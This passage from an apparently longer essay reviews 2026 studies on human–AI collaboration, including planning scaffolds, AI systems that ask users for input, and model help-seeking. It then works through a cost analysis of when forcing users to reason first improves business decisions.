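Metacognitive scaffolds are prompts that help people plan, monitor and evaluate their own work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* tests only prompts for planning. In the experiment, 297 people in the United States each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and one on how a client should introduce hybrid work.

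About half of the participants used a scaffold for the first brief. After they typed a request, a panel showed questions about what message they wanted to convey, to whom, and what they wanted the reader to do. A second panel then listed approaches to the analysis, ways of structuring the brief and issues to consider. The AI wrote these options to fit the request, and participants could change them. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot and a document to edit. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

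Another AI model scored the briefs from 1 to 4. People with the scaffold scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief (*g* = 0.29) and, after the scaffold was removed, 0.07 points higher on the second (*g* = 0.21). Human raters, who scored 107 of the briefs, favored the scaffold group by more than 0.4 points on both. They saw headings and other formatting, which the researchers had removed for the AI, so some of their preference may have been for tidier documents.

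People who used the scaffold spent 27.8 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.4 minutes for those without it. They also reported more mental effort, rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. On the second brief, both groups took just under 11 minutes. The people who had used the scaffold kept a small advantage, and their prompts stated goals more clearly and divided the work into more definite parts.

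Some evidence suggests that people who used the scaffold also remembered more. Three days later, 65 percent of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 percent of the others. But only about half of the participants answered the follow-up survey, and naming a topic is an easy test of memory.

The study can't show that the recommendations in the better briefs were right, and it didn't compare the scaffold with a fixed list of questions, which would be much easier to build. One participant complained about having to choose between goals such as being persuasive and appealing to emotion, and the researchers took this as a sign that such choices require expertise. The manager might have the same trouble if she had to choose between analytical approaches in a panel, but she could more easily say whether she wants to protect revenue or profit.

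### When the system asks the person

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual arrangement by having the AI organise the task and call on the person when it needs a judgment, a fact or preference that only the person knows, or permission to go ahead. Unlike the systems that hand over whole cases, this design can ask for a single missing piece.

People answer such requests better if they know what the answer is for. In this framework, the AI first explains the goal of the task and how the two will work together, then guides the person through it in steps. It should also be open about its limits, explain and correct its mistakes, and confirm the solution at the end. If a system only asked the manager "Was the previous quarter normal?", she wouldn't know what counted as normal or why it mattered. The system should tell her what it has found, what its data leave out, how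 her answer would change the result, and that she can say she doesn't know.

Tang and colleagues tested the framework with 32 people. Half planned trips on a budget and half outlined stories, and each person worked for 15 minutes with this system and 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot based on the same model. Performance was better when the AI could call on the person, and the trip planners found the work less demanding. That is encouraging, but only 16 people did each task. The AI also relied on profiles in which people rated their own abilities. If people judge themselves as poorly as Fügener and colleagues found, such a system may ask for the wrong kind of help.

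An AI also has to recognise when it needs help, and models differ in when they seek it. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave three models the same incomplete medical cases and let them decide, ask for information or leave the case to someone else. Each pair of models chose differently in 34 to 62 percent of cases. In 105 cases where one model, Qwen, asked for information, the study compared the effects of targeted and randomly chosen information. Qwen went on to decide 60 cases with random information, getting 40 right, and 71 with targeted information, getting 46 right. Targeted information did not make its decisions more accurate, and the increase in the number of decisions could be due to chance.

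A model can also help people reason with each other. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 52 of 92 groups (57 percent) reached the right decision when a language model facilitated, compared with 15 of 46 (33 percent) without one. The manager might get a similar benefit from a discussion with the people who visit her retailers, since they may know things that she and the system don't.

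### The sales question redesigned

These designs could be combined for the manager's question. The following version is an illustration, not a tested protocol.

Before the system shows her anything, the manager writes down at least three possible causes of the fall in sales, such as the competitor's price, full warehouses and a holiday that moved. She also writes down what would change her decision. For instance, she might not cut the price if sales to the affected retailers are no lower than a year ago. Listing several causes matters because the people in Ming's forecasting study who used AI to check a guess they already had did worst. She also shouldn't tell the system which cause she favours, since Miao and colleagues found that a belief stated in the prompt can steer an analysis.

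Next, the system asks her to choose how to measure sales. It explains in plain language that "sales" could mean orders or shipments, that it could compare last quarter with the quarter before or with the same quarter a year earlier, and that one growing chain could distort the result. She chooses before she sees any results, so she can't pick the version whose result she likes best. Her choice could still be bad, so the system should also report the other reasonable versions, marked as alternatives.

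It then asks her about events that are missing from the data. Using the invented figures from earlier, it could tell her that the retailers who were offered the competitor's lower price bought 25 percent more in the quarter before last than in the same quarter a year earlier, and that the growing chain accounted for only half of the increase. It would explain that it has no stock figures, and that if the other retailers were filling their warehouses, the later fall in their purchases is weak evidence about the effect of the price. She may not know whether they were, but she can now ask two or three of them.

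The system gives its explanation and recommendation only after the manager has listed possible causes herself, and it links each figure to the calculation behind it. She then compares its answer with her list. If the system's explanation is missing from her list, she has learned of a possible cause she hadn't considered. If one of her causes is missing from the system's analysis, she can ask for a test of it or find out what data a test would need.

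This would probably help most with omissions, which Virk and Liu's marketers found hard to notice when they read a finished analysis. But someone who doesn't think of full warehouses while reading may not think of them while writing a list, and the system may not prompt for them. The manager could also learn to type three causes without thinking, just to get to the answer.

### When the extra effort pays

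The obvious objection is that all this wastes time when the AI is reliable. It can also make decisions worse. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If the AI is wrong with probability *e*, the expected change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

19*e* − 5(1 − *e*) = 24*e* − 5.

Forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. The simulated AI was wrong 25 percent of the time, so the benefit was tiny. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong 10 percent of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy by about 2.6 points. The threshold is rough because the 5-point loss when the AI is right is estimated from rounded averages and could be partly due to chance.

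Buçinca and colleagues reply that a system could use forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems confront users with open disagreement between several AIs, but they also accept that effortless design suits low-stakes lookups. Their proposal is theoretical, and showing people an argument for a second answer didn't make participants more accurate overall in Bansal and colleagues' study.

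Predicting which answers are wrong is difficult, but a company often knows in advance which decisions would be expensive to get wrong. Suppose writing down causes takes the manager ten minutes, which costs $15. If a wrong answer costs $500, the exercise has to prevent one error in every 33 questions, after subtracting any errors it causes. If a wrong price cut costs $10,000, preventing one error in every 667 questions is enough. The company could therefore require the exercise for price changes above a certain size and for questions that depend on facts outside its data, while letting the manager look up last month's orders without interruption.

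These designs would probably have to require users to do their own reasoning, because people tend to skip effort whose benefit they can't see. In the scaffold experiment, 40 percent of participants pasted much of the task's wording into the chatbot for their second brief, even though the best briefs could earn a £20 bonus.

A rule based on cost will still miss some mistakes, because a routine total that counts orders twice can feed into an expensive decision later. The company could also apply the exercise to a few routine questions chosen at random and record how often it changes an answer and whether the change is right.
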